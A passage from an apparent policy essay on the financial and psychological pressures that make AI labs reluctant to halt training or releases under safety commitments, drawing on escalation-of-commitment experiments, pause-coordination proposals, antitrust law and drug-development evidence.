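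Both sides may be right about different people. Infrastructure staff are easy to move and would have little reason to leave. The post was mainly about the researchers who push models forward, and they might resent safety work even if they could start it immediately. A third commenter's suggestion would make the move easier for everyone, because a lab that already devotes tens of percent of its people to safety can absorb the rest gradually, whereas a lab with a tiny safety team has nowhere to put them.

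Anthropic has since shown that it can move at least some of these researchers. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is transferring more than 100 technical employees from the teams that train and run its models to safety and security work, and had already moved dozens in the preceding months. This counts against the most pessimistic view, but Anthropic chose the timing itself. A safety-triggered halt could come without warning and affect several times as many people.

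Paid leave also works only for a short halt, not one that lasts years. One critic of the post pointed out that expertise in frontier models is rare mainly because few people have had access to large clusters of chips. If a halted lab pays its researchers to stay at home, rivals will train new ones, so paid leave only delays the rivals.

### Revenue

A lab that halts a release can recover some of the lost revenue by selling its older models. The amount depends on how many customers stay and what they will pay. Suppose 1,000 companies would each pay $10 million a year for a new model. The lab halts it and offers them last year's model at $6 million. If 600 accept and 400 go to a rival, the lab takes in $3.6 billion instead of $10 billion. If 900 accept, it takes in $5.4 billion. Even if every customer stayed, the lab would lose $4 billion, because the older model is worth less to them.

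Customers are most likely to accept the older model when it already does what they need. A company that uses AI to sort emails gains little from a better one, while a software company whose programmers work with AI all day may gain a great deal. Customers are also more likely to stay if switching is difficult. A bank that has built a model into its systems and put it through a security review will hesitate to repeat the process because of a short delay. What rivals are selling matters most, because a halted lab's customers have little reason to leave if nobody has a better model.

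Businesses bring in about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which treats this as a sign that they will stay. But their contracts appear to give Anthropic little protection, and Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these customers can leave at any time.

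Anthropic's results in the summer of 2026 offer a partial test, because its models compared badly with OpenAI's at the time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's revenue still rose by 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to the quality of the models, though some observers blamed the season. A lab with a less attractive product can evidently keep growing in a fast-growing market, at least for three months. Customers may be less patient with a halt, because the lab may be unable to tell them when a better model will arrive.

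A lab recovers less from its older model the longer a halt lasts. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI noted that open models small enough for a personal computer match the capabilities of frontier models in less than a year. Customers can then run something comparable on their own machines, so a lab still selling its older model has to cut prices or compete on something else, such as how well its products fit into a customer's software. Multiplying an estimate of R for a six-week halt therefore won't give the figure for a year-long one.

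Another objection is that investors are paying for future models, which older models cannot replace even if every customer stays. Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, which is 27 to 30 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Investors would not pay that much for a company that planned to sell the same models indefinitely. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have its models build their successors, and the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed.

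A rough calculation shows how much a short delay could matter to shareholders. Suppose they value next year's profits 10 percent less than this year's, and a halt postpones all of the company's future profits by six weeks. The company would then be worth about 1.2 percent less. At a valuation of $1.9 trillion, that is about $23 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter. The loss from delay alone would be smaller, since existing models would keep earning during the halt. The total loss would be much larger if investors concluded that a rival would now win the market or that more halts were coming.

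Sales of the older model can cover the lab's costs even if a fall in the share price leaves its owners much poorer. Steady sales will do little to reassure managers who hold much of their wealth in the company's shares.

### Why other projects cannot replace a lead

A lab's lead is relative to other labs, so it shrinks whenever they advance and the leader doesn't. If a lab is three months ahead and stops for six weeks while its rivals continue at the same pace, it loses half its lead. It may earn good money in those six weeks by selling older models and renting out chips, but it can recover the lead only by advancing faster than its rivals later.

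*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A halt of a few weeks would therefore erase much of an American lab's lead over its domestic rivals but leave most of its lead over Chinese ones.

The lab can limit the damage by continuing research on a smaller scale. According to Rojas, Amodei expects such work to make up for "some (but far from all)" of Anthropic's current delay. But the work that best protects a lead is also the most likely to defeat the purpose of the halt. Alaga and Schuett warn that if developers spend a pause improving their methods on small models, capabilities could jump when large training runs resume. Regulators would then have less time to react than if the lab had never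 stopped. Safety research can carry the same risk, since some techniques that make models safer also make them more capable.

Denain and Wu also reason that, because most research computing goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer could copy the leader's result for a fraction of the original cost. The evidence for this is thin. MiniMax, which devoted a larger share of its computing to final training, fits the account, but Z.ai does not.

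The theory implies that a lab may lose a little less by halting a release than it seems. Followers learn from published research and rumours, but also by studying a released model's behaviour and training on its answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's finding that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Rivals cannot do this with an unreleased model. Withholding a model may therefore slow the companies that copy it, though it does little to slow a close rival with its own research.

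Amodei also values a lead because it helps Anthropic promote safety. In Amodei's view, a company that adopts good practices puts pressure on others to match them, because recruits and customers notice, and the pressure is stronger when the company is ahead. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. If a lead does bring this influence, a lab that cares about safety loses both profit and influence when it falls behind. The belief is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead, and it gives the most safety-minded managers a reason to break a promise to halt.

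### Stopping together

The main way to keep a lab that halts from losing its lead is for its rivals to stop too. Alaga and Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a scheme that would begin by testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models. Researchers then work out why the model failed and add safeguards. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

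This changes the calculation for a lab that would otherwise have stopped alone. The invented lab from the previous section loses 4 billion dollars by halting and 2 billion by breaking its promise. Suppose 2.5 billion of the loss from halting comes from customers, staff and advantages that pass to rivals who keep going. If those rivals stop too, halting costs only 1.5 billion, so the lab keeps its promise without any substitute project. Its older model also becomes easier to sell, because no rival can release a better one.

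The other labs bear a loss they would otherwise have avoided, and they may suspect the motives of whoever called the pause. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a leading lab might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and that lagging labs might want one so that they could catch up. They propose that developers test openly and protect whistleblowers. The scheme can also take away substitutes, because it requires labs to restrict access to similar models already on sale.

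Investors might threaten to withdraw their money, but Alaga and Schuett think this is manageable if the leading labs act together, because investors who left would have to accept lower returns from less capable companies. This depends on nearly all the leading labs taking part, since a single strong lab outside the scheme would give investors, customers and staff somewhere to go.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who makes the labs comply. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that they also differ in legal risk.

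| Version | Who enforces the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Labs sign a pausing agreement | The other labs, through contractual penalties | High |
| Labs each hire the same auditor | The auditor | Lower, but still present |
| A law requires the pause | A regulator | Largely disappears |

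The difficulty in the United States is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and a standard example is an agreement between competitors to limit output. A pausing agreement is, in form, a promise by competitors not to develop or sell certain products. The terms that would make it work, such as duties to notify one another, compliance checks and penalties for leaving, would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

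Felstead doubts that a court would accept safety as a justification, because of a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." A court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on people outside the market. But a lab's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages if the lab lost, and lawsuits from states that need not follow the federal government's lead.

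Alaga and Schuett preferred the common auditor as the best compromise between what would be useful and what labs might accept, with a legal requirement to follow eventually. They expected separate contracts with a third party to avoid the antitrust problem, though they noted that they were not specialists. Felstead is less confident, because one lab's failed test still stops another lab's product even if the labs never speak to each other, and a court could treat the separate contracts as a joint restraint.

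Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a worthwhile pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country. Felstead would prefer Congress to require a halt when models cross specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law would settle the antitrust question for American labs but would not stop Chinese ones. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that fears of China catching up were overblown, partly because they expected pauses to be too short for that. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, their view still holds for a halt of several weeks, but not for a year-long one.

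## Experiments on dropping a project when an alternative exists

The condition for a halt, L − qR ≤ P, leaves out the money a lab has already spent on training, but managers may find that money hard to ignore. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied escalation of commitment, which means continuing to invest in a course of action despite evidence that one should stop. Several of their experiments tested whether people stop more readily when they have another use for the money. If they do, a substitute project could make a halt more likely both by recovering income and by making managers more willing to stop despite what they have already spent.

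### Why people keep going

The best-known experiment is Barry Staw's from 1976, which Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. Staw had 240 students at the University of Illinois make financial decisions for an invented company. Some chose which of its two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that a previous officer had chosen. They then saw five years of results and split another $20 million between the divisions. Students whose chosen division did badly gave it about $13 million, more than any other group gave to the division that got the first $10 million.

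Staw's explanation was self-justification. Cutting off a failing division means admitting it was a bad choice, and giving it more money can postpone that admission.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested how money already spent on a project affects the decision to continue it. They asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90 percent complete, another firm began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, and was much faster and more economical. Of the 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 percent of the research money to finish their own plane. Another 60 students read that the company had not started such a plane, and that an employee had proposed building one with the last $1 million of the research budget. Only 10 of the 60 agreed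 to spend the money, although the competing plane was the same.

Both groups were deciding whether to spend a million dollars on an inferior plane, so the difference came from what the company had already done. This is the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a project because of what one has already spent on it. Arkes and Blumer think people do this because they do not want to appear wasteful. Knowing about the effect did not seem to help. On another question, economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester were no better at ignoring them than psychology students who had never taken economics.

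Arkes and Blumer also gave the plane stories to new groups and asked them to estimate the chance of financial success. Those told they had already invested gave an average of 41 percent, compared with 34 percent for the others. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this greater optimism led people to continue or resulted from their decision to continue.

### Money spent and work remaining

A project that has used 90 percent of its budget is usually almost finished too, so Arkes and Blumer's students may have been responding to how little work remained. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland raised this objection in 1993. When they varied spending and progress separately, people's willingness to continue depended on how much of the work was complete, and the amount spent made little difference. The tendency to continue a project because it is nearly finished is called the completion effect.

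Meyer (2012), in *Early termination of failing projects*, describes a 2000 experiment by Boehne and Paese that compared the sunk cost and completion effects with a plain profit motive, under which people finish a project if it will sell for more than the remaining work costs. Boehne and Paese found very strong support for the completion effect, some for the profit motive and none for the sunk cost effect. Meyer suggests that as the end approaches, people may replace the project's original goal with the goal of finishing it.

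Keil, Truex and Mixon (1995), in *The Effects of Sunk Cost and Project Completion on Information Technology Project Escalation*, asked business students whether to continue funding a software project with uncertain prospects. The students were more willing to continue when the company had spent more and when the project was closer to completion, but they were more likely to justify their decision by the money spent than by how close the project was to completion. A manager who talks about the billions already invested in a model may therefore be responding partly to how little work remains.

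The two effects can lead to different predictions about which AI project would be harder to stop. Suppose one lab has spent $1 billion on a training run and is halfway through, while another has spent $100 million and needs two more days. The sunk cost effect would make the first run harder to stop than the second, and the completion effect would do the reverse.

Wanting to finish is also less clearly a mistake than wanting to recover sunk costs. With two more days of computing, the second lab would have a complete model, which is a good commercial reason to continue when customers are waiting for it. In the radar story, being close to finishing was no reason to continue, because customers could already buy a better plane.

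### When the money has another use

The students in Staw's experiment escalated even though they had a better alternative. When their chosen division did badly, the other division was improving, and they could have moved all $20 million to it. Later researchers changed the alternative itself, or how clearly people saw it, and mostly found that this helped people drop the failing project.

In an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that participants committed less to a failing investment when they could choose another one. Northcraft and Neale (1986) found that people were less inclined to continue when they saw the opportunity costs spelled out, meaning what they would give up by not using the money elsewhere.

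Northcraft and Neale's result fits a wider finding that people often overlook alternatives that nobody mentions. In the experiment that started this line of research, 75 percent of participants said they would buy a DVD for $14.99. When the option of not buying included the words "keep the money for other purchases", only 55 percent said they would buy it. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 such experiments and found a much smaller average effect of 0.22 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The average fell to 0.16 when the original experiments were excluded. An AI lab's managers presumably know that idle chips have other uses, so a memo reminding them would probably make even less difference.

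Keil and colleagues varied whether students had an alternative course of action, along with how much money had been spent and how much of the project was complete. The students escalated their commitment less when they had an alternative. This is evidence for the substitute idea because it suggests that an alternative can weaken the influence of money spent and work completed, even when both are present.

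Buxton and Rivers set a harder test, with a project that was always 90 percent complete. They varied whether the company had an alternative investment, whether monitoring of the decision-maker was low or high, and whether the loss was small, medium or large, which made 12 combinations. People were less likely to continue when they had an alternative, and the size of the loss also mattered, but monitoring had no significant effect overall. Buxton and Rivers had predicted that people would abandon the project if they had an alternative, faced a large loss and were closely monitored, but this prediction failed. People did lean towards stopping when they had the same alternative and large loss but were under little monitoring. Their likelihood of continuing was then significantly below the midpoint on a scale from 0 to 100, but the result was only marginal when they had to answer yes or no.

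With 12 combinations, one could stand out by luck, so this result is not a good reason for labs to monitor their managers less. The overall effect of the alternative is more trustworthy because it is based on all the participants. It also shows that an alternative can still matter very late in a project.

An alternative can be less attractive when accepting it makes a recent purchase look like a waste. In another of Arkes and Blumer's experiments, a printing company had just spent $200,000 on either new delivery trucks or a new press. A bankrupt competitor then offered it a computerised press for $10,000 that would be 50 percent faster than the company's current one and cost about half as much to run. Of the students whose company had bought trucks, 49 of 64 took the bargain. Of those whose company had bought a press, only 43 of 81 did, and some who refused said that they already had a good,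 expensive new press.

An AI lab that has spent billions on a replacement for last year's model may feel the same reluctance to go back to selling the old one. Moving the chips idled by the halt to a small phone model causes less of this reluctance, because the phone model has its own purpose and does not make the halted model look unnecessary.

A lab with several teams competing for idle chips might be slower to halt a training run than a lab with one obvious substitute project, though this is conjecture. Managers may find it hard to choose between two equally good uses for the chips, and they can avoid choosing by letting the run continue. This would add a reason for Alaga and Schuett's advice that labs plan in advance which projects would use vacant computing capacity, because managers would already have made the choice when a halt was needed.

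An alternative may also help by giving managers something to do. In four experiments, Feldman and Wong found that people deciding whether to continue or stop preferred to act. They escalated their commitment more when continuing was described as acting and stopping as doing nothing than when the descriptions were reversed (d = 0.37). A lab's leaders can describe a halt as waiting, or as moving a few hundred engineers to security work and the phone model. The second description may be easier to accept, but a lab can use it honestly only if it has a substitute project.

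### How well the findings have held up

In 2012 Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies of escalation. According to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, they found strong evidence that people escalate more after spending more money and time. They also examined a rival explanation for Staw's result, that people who choose a project usually liked it better to begin with. Liking the project had a small effect, which they judged too weak to explain the whole effect of having chosen it.

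Staw's own experiment has replicated less well. Dhanda and colleagues repeated it with 400 Americans recruited online. The table gives the average amount, in millions of dollars, that participants put into the division that received the first investment, out of a total of $20 million.

| Who made the first choice | Division then did well | Division then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 11.5 | 8.4 |
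| Someone else | 9.0 | 7.0 |

People gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, as Staw had found, and the effect was moderate (d = 0.41). But they gave less to a division that was doing badly, the opposite of Staw's result. Participants who had picked the failing division moved most of the new money to the other one. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw, lists one attempt with mixed results and a failed attempt by Białek and colleagues, whose 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects.

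These replications undermine the claim that bad news makes people more committed, but not the claim that people favour projects they started. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, tested the second claim with real money. In their first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds of a card game based on poker, in which they could spend points to reveal another card or keep the points they had left. They were more likely to spend points if they had made the earlier bets in that round than if the computer had made them.

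In two further experiments, players who had made the earlier bets themselves were more likely to continue than players for whom an algorithm had chosen the optimal bets, so their attachment did not come from having made better bets. It also made their decisions worse. Players who had not made the earlier bets were more likely to make the opposite mistake and quit too soon.

Most of the evidence comes from students or online volunteers, but *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) studied 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. The employees read that their division had set aside $100,000 to win a customer and had spent $60,000, but that the customer would probably choose a competitor. They could stop, or risk the other $40,000 for a 20 percent chance of earning back the full $100,000, a poor bet worth $20,000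 on average. Dunegan and colleagues found that a company could reduce escalation by handing the decision to a new manager who had not approved the original spending, but only under some conditions.

Even these employees were reading about an invented situation. Meyer complains that none of the research in the review studied managers responsible for balancing a set of projects. Some evidence about such managers comes from drug companies, which regularly decide whether to abandon one of several candidate medicines.

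### A dangerous model that works

A harder problem in applying this research to AI labs is that the experiments involved failing projects. The plane was slower than its rival, the division was losing money and the customer was about to sign with someone else. But a safety trigger often fires because a model works well. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is probably also very good at helping honest chemists, and customers would pay for it.

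The manager of such a model belongs in the top-left cell of Dhanda and colleagues' table, having chosen a project that is succeeding. Commitment was highest in that cell, at $11.5 million out of $20 million. The replications are reassuring about failing projects, because people mostly moved their money elsewhere. But they did so because the projects were performing poorly, and a dangerous model does not give managers that reason to switch.

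The alternatives also differ in value. In escalation experiments, the alternative is typically better than the failing project, so switching is the rational choice and researchers can treat a failure to switch as bias. A halted lab's substitute is usually worth less than the model it replaces. The hypothetical lab described earlier loses $4 billion by halting and recovers $2.5 billion from its substitute. If its managers prefer to release the model, that can be a rational financial choice, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

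Stating the opportunity costs helped in Northcraft and Neale's experiment but could backfire in an AI lab, because a careful comparison of what the chips could earn would often show that the halted model is their most profitable use. The comparison would favour halting only if it included the consequences of breaking the promise and the harm the model might do.

The effect of having started a project appeared in Dhanda and colleagues' study whether the division did well or badly, so it probably applies to an executive who fought for a model's budget and must now decide whether to shelve it. Giving the decision to somebody else should help. Doerflinger and colleagues' results suggest that the new decision-maker might stop the project too readily, but when a model may be dangerous, halting unnecessarily is usually the less harmful mistake.

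The sunk cost effect could also carry over, though the evidence for it is more mixed. It would matter most when a lab would lose similar amounts by halting and by breaking its promise. With a substitute that is certain to continue, the invented lab loses $1.5 billion by halting and $2 billion by breaking its promise. Suppose it has already spent $1 billion on training. If its managers count more than $0.5 billion of that as an additional loss from halting, they release the model, even though the money is gone either way.

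Halting need not make the training money look wasted, because a lab can often save a partly trained model and resume when the safeguards are ready. In the experiments, stopping usually meant giving up on the project. If Arkes and Blumer are right that people mainly want to avoid appearing wasteful, managers should find a temporary halt easier to accept than a permanent one. But under the commitment Karnofsky described, a lab that could not protect its weights should not keep the model, and deleting it would waste the investment.

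The optimism that Arkes and Blumer observed is more worrying, although we can only guess that it would take the same form in an AI lab. The students they studied became more hopeful about a plane's sales. Managers who have invested in a model might become more hopeful about its safety, or about how soon the missing safeguards will arrive. The evidence on dangerous capabilities is often ambiguous enough to allow such optimism.

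### Stopping early or late in a training run

A lab has good financial reasons to resist a late halt even if its managers ignore sunk costs. Suppose the invented lab has paid for its chips in advance, and the computing power for a whole training run would be worth $1 billion in other work. Sales of its older model recover another $1.5 billion no matter when it halts, and both substitutes are secure. The lab still loses $4 billion in income from the new model if it halts, and $2 billion if it breaks its promise to halt.

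If the lab stops when the run is 10 percent complete, it can move 90 percent of the computing power to other projects. It recovers 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4, so its net loss from halting is 4 − 2.4 = 1.6, and it keeps its promise. If it stops at 90 percent, it can move only 10 percent of the computing power. It would then recover 1.6 and have a net loss of 2.4, so it carries on with the run. The lab would halt at any point up to the middle of the run, but not later.

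Suppose the run costs $1 billion, spread evenly over its length, and managers count half of what they have spent so far as a loss from halting. At the halfway point this adds $0.25 billion, which is enough to make them continue. They would halt only during the first third of the run. The completion effect would make a late halt even harder, but its size in dollars can't be estimated from the experiments.

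This creates a difficulty, because the evidence of danger usually improves as training goes on. Early in a run, testers have to judge the finished model from its predecessors and partly trained versions, but near the end they can test something close to the model the lab would sell. Better evidence could raise P, since managers who were sure the model was dangerous would be more reluctant to release it, and outsiders would find it harder to excuse them if they did. But a lab that waits for that evidence will have fewer resources to redeploy and a stronger urge to finish. This supports Karnofsky's view that development should pause as soon as warning signs appear. A lab could also set its stopping rules before the run begins, when it has spent nothing and is far from finishing.

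Managers near the end of a training run may propose finishing it and halting only the release. This would satisfy their wish to complete the model, but it is not safe if the weights are too easy to steal or if the danger comes from the lab's own use of the model.

A release halt also leaves the lab with less to redeploy. Once training ends, the training chips are free for the next project whether or not the lab sells the model, so they no longer count towards R. The lab can still sell its older model and use the computing power it had set aside for the new model's customers. In the example, the lab can recover only $1.5 billion from the older model, so halting the release costs it $2.5 billion and it breaks its promise.

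Anthropic's six-week delay, announced in November 2026, came before pretraining started. On this reasoning, that was the easiest time to stop, because the lab could still move nearly all of the run's computing power to other projects and no one had a nearly finished model to give up. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would stop a run in its last week.

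## Drug companies with one candidate and with many

Drug companies regularly face the kind of decision that the escalation experiments imitate. They test a candidate drug in stages, and after each stage managers decide whether to pay for the next. A Phase I trial mainly checks whether the drug is safe, usually in fewer than 30 people. Phase II tests safety and effectiveness in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III in up to several thousand. The company can then ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell the drug.

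Like drug companies, AI labs develop their products in costly steps and can stop between them. Drug companies are easier to study because some have a single candidate while others have dozens, and because later trials show whether it was wise to continue. But an American drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a drug, whereas an AI lab can usually release a model without outside approval.

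### Who gives up on a weak drug

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies took into Phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. They classed companies with annual revenue above $30 million as mature. These companies had drugs on the market or close to it, and typically many more in development. The young companies had no drug on the market and usually only one or two candidates.

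Within two years, the young companies had moved 59 of their 96 candidates (61.4 percent) into Phase II, and the mature companies had moved 63 of 139 (45.3 percent). The young companies' candidates then did worse. Tumours shrank in about 6 percent of patients in their Phase II trials, compared with 12 percent in the mature companies' trials. Within three years, 13.6 percent of the young companies' Phase II candidates had reached Phase III, compared with 34.9 percent of the mature companies'. By the time of the study, the FDA had approved 8.5 percent of the young companies' Phase II candidates and 28.6 percent of the mature companies'.

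Mature companies took about three candidates into Phase II for each one that reached Phase III, while young companies took more than seven. Guedj and Scharfstein cite an average cost of $23.5 million per Phase II trial, in 2000 dollars.

The pattern was strongest among young companies that had at least $30 million in cash.

| | Mature companies | Young companies with little cash | Young companies with more cash |
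|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Of these, moved to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

The 3.2 percent is one drug out of 31. That sample is too small for the exact figure to be reliable, but the gap from the mature companies' 34.9 percent is too wide to be explained by chance.

Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation is that managers will not abandon their only viable candidate. A manager who cared only about the shareholders would start Phase II if

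**pX − I ≥ A**

Here p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is the drug's value if it does, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could recover from the compound by stopping. A manager who would lose something personally by stopping adds a private benefit, b, to the left side.

Suppose a drug has a 10 percent chance of being worth $200 million, the trial costs $24 million and the compound is worth nothing if the company stops. Continuing loses the shareholders $4 million on average (20 − 24). But if the company would close without the drug, and the manager values their job at $5 million, the manager continues. A research chief with 30 candidates may enjoy running trials just as much, but would get that enjoyment from any of the 30, so it gives the chief no reason to keep the weak drug over a better one, and the chief switches to the better one.

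Cash matters in this account because a young company without it has to ask investors to pay for Phase II, and they can refuse if the drug looks poor. This supports the distinction between substitutes and independent income. A cash reserve covers a company's expenses during a halt, but it gives managers nothing else to work on and frees them from needing investors who might have told them to stop. Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause would have been as useful to managers who wanted to continue as to those who wanted to pause.

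### Other differences between the companies

Nobody assigned these companies to have one candidate or many, so something else about young companies could explain the results. For instance, they might have sensibly pursued drugs that were unlikely to succeed but would be extremely valuable if they did. Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign of this. The young companies' drugs were about as novel as the others, and accounting for novelty and market size did not change the result. The drugs young companies brought to market earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year, compared with $99.7 million for the mature companies' drugs. That comparison includes only seven launches by young companies, though, and large companies also have better sales forces.

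Mature companies may also be better at running trials. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira found a similar but weaker pattern in 2003 and attributed it to experience. Inexperience could explain the young companies' poor results in Phase II, but it is harder to see why inexperience would affect young companies with plenty of cash so much more than those without.

A third possibility is that young companies start with worse drugs. In *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2007) tried to separate the quality of a company's compounds from its willingness to take a chance on them. They followed, until 2005, 3,311 projects that companies had begun testing in the laboratory and in animals between 1980 and 1994. In their model, a company estimates each compound's chance of winning approval and takes it into human trials if that chance is above a threshold, which is the cost of development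 divided by the expected revenue.

Arora and colleagues estimate that biotech companies founded after 1988 were willing to try a compound in humans with a 3 percent chance of approval, whereas established drug companies wanted 13 percent. The younger biotechs still looked the most selective on a simple count, taking about 30 percent of their compounds into human trials compared with 57 percent for established companies, because their compounds were weaker. The young companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study probably also had both weaker compounds and lower thresholds, so their lower success rates overstate how much was due to reluctance to stop. The estimated gap in thresholds is also imprecise, and it is no longer statistically significant once the model accounts for the number and variety of each company's projects.

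In Arora and colleagues' model, adding about 46 projects had surprisingly little effect on a company's threshold. Companies with projects spread over more diseases were more selective, as one would expect if alternatives make it easier to reject a project. But those that had started many projects against the same disease were less selective, perhaps because experience had made their trials cheaper. Biotechs founded before 1988 had a threshold of 11 percent, close to that of the established companies. They may have learned to be stricter as they grew, or the less strict ones may have gone out of business.

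Financing is another possible explanation. *Agency Problem in Learning* (Li, 2025) models a biotech company that receives money from investors each time its drug advances, so it thinks mainly about the next payment. In the same model, a large company pays for trials from its own profits and counts every future cost. Li reports that after negative results, biotech companies were 12.3 percent more likely than large ones to continue to the next trial. Li's regressions also show that large companies drop fewer drugs overall, so the firmer finding is that large companies react more strongly to bad news.

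In Guedj and Scharfstein's data, young companies with little cash were much less eager to continue development than those with more cash. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies continued only to impress investors. Still, investors can be too hopeful as well as too strict, and an AI lab that raises money every few months could feel pressure to show progress regardless of what else it was developing.

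### Moving money inside a large company

Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation builds on Jeremy Stein's 1997 paper *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*. An internal capital market is the process by which a company's headquarters divides money among its projects. Headquarters can move money from the worst projects to the best at any time, and even a chief executive who mainly wants to run a large business will usually prefer to run one full of good projects. A bank that lends to ten separate companies cannot easily move money between them in this way, and managers of a company with poor prospects seldom hand their funds back.

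This depends on scarcity, because a headquarters that can pay for everything has no need to drop one project to fund another. AI labs in 2026 are so short of computing power that they fit the theory well, but the headquarters in Stein's theory moves resources to the most profitable project, which may be the dangerous model.

In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), Scharfstein and Stein explained how office politics can defeat the process. The manager of a weak division has little productive work to do, so they spend time making themselves harder to lose, for example by cultivating job offers elsewhere. The chief executive then has to offer something to keep them. Because chief executives answer to shareholders for salaries, they may find it easier to increase the division's investment budget than the manager's pay. Weak divisions therefore get too much money at the expense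 of strong ones. Similarly, the leader of a halted project at an AI lab could threaten to join a rival, and the chief executive might let the work resume to keep them.

Large drug companies seem to hold on to projects for poor reasons. In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) studied more than 10,000 clinical trial projects to see what happened when trials finished later than planned. Some trials ran late because the hospitals were busy with other trials, which has no bearing on whether a drug works, so companies should have ignored these delays when deciding whether to continue. Instead, when such a delay was one standard deviation longer, companies were about 4 percentage points less likely to drop the project, compared with an average of 31 percent.

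The effect was nearly the same when Guenzel and Liu looked only at companies with more than ten projects, so having alternatives evidently did not stop managers from being attached to a project that had already taken so much time. A change of chief executive made more difference, as the effect was about twice as strong when the same person led the company at the start and end of the trial. This fits the laboratory finding that people favour projects they started. Companies that had long delays also began fewer new projects, especially against other diseases, so holding on to the old project left them with fewer alternatives later.

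How companies pay managers can cause similar trouble. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, found that 14 percent of the companies in their sample tied managers' pay to research goals in 2000 and 69 percent did in 2020. A common goal is the number of drugs that advance to the next phase. At companies with such schemes, drugs developed in-house succeeded less often in Phase II than drugs licensed from others. At that stage the research team knows more than its superiors about a drug's prospects, and failure is so common that few people get blamed for it. A large company can therefore give its managers the same private benefit from continuing a project that a small company's managers have. An AI lab that paid bonuses for launching models could do the same.

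Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2007), in *Valuing R&D Projects in a Portfolio*, measured how companies' stock-market values changed after a drug failed in Phase III. They found that a project was worth less to a company that had other projects aimed at the same market, so its failure cost that company less. This is close to a direct measurement of R, the part of the loss that a substitute recovers. They did not test whether such companies were quicker to stop projects.

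Companies with many projects may also give up on good ones. Hammoudeh, Krieger and Xu (2023), in *Dusting Off the Old Ones*, found that drugs large companies licensed to startups were more likely to win approval than comparable drugs they kept. This may be because the startups picked the best drugs on offer, or because a company with few other projects gives each drug more attention. If the second explanation is right, the same commitment that leads small companies to continue with bad drugs also leads them to continue with some good ones that a larger company would have dropped.

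### Torcetrapib

Large drug companies tend to have both other projects to turn to and a decision-maker who is often not the person whose career depends on the drug. Either might make it easier to stop a drug's development. In the case of torcetrapib, the decision-maker's career did not depend on the drug, but the company had almost no other projects to turn to.

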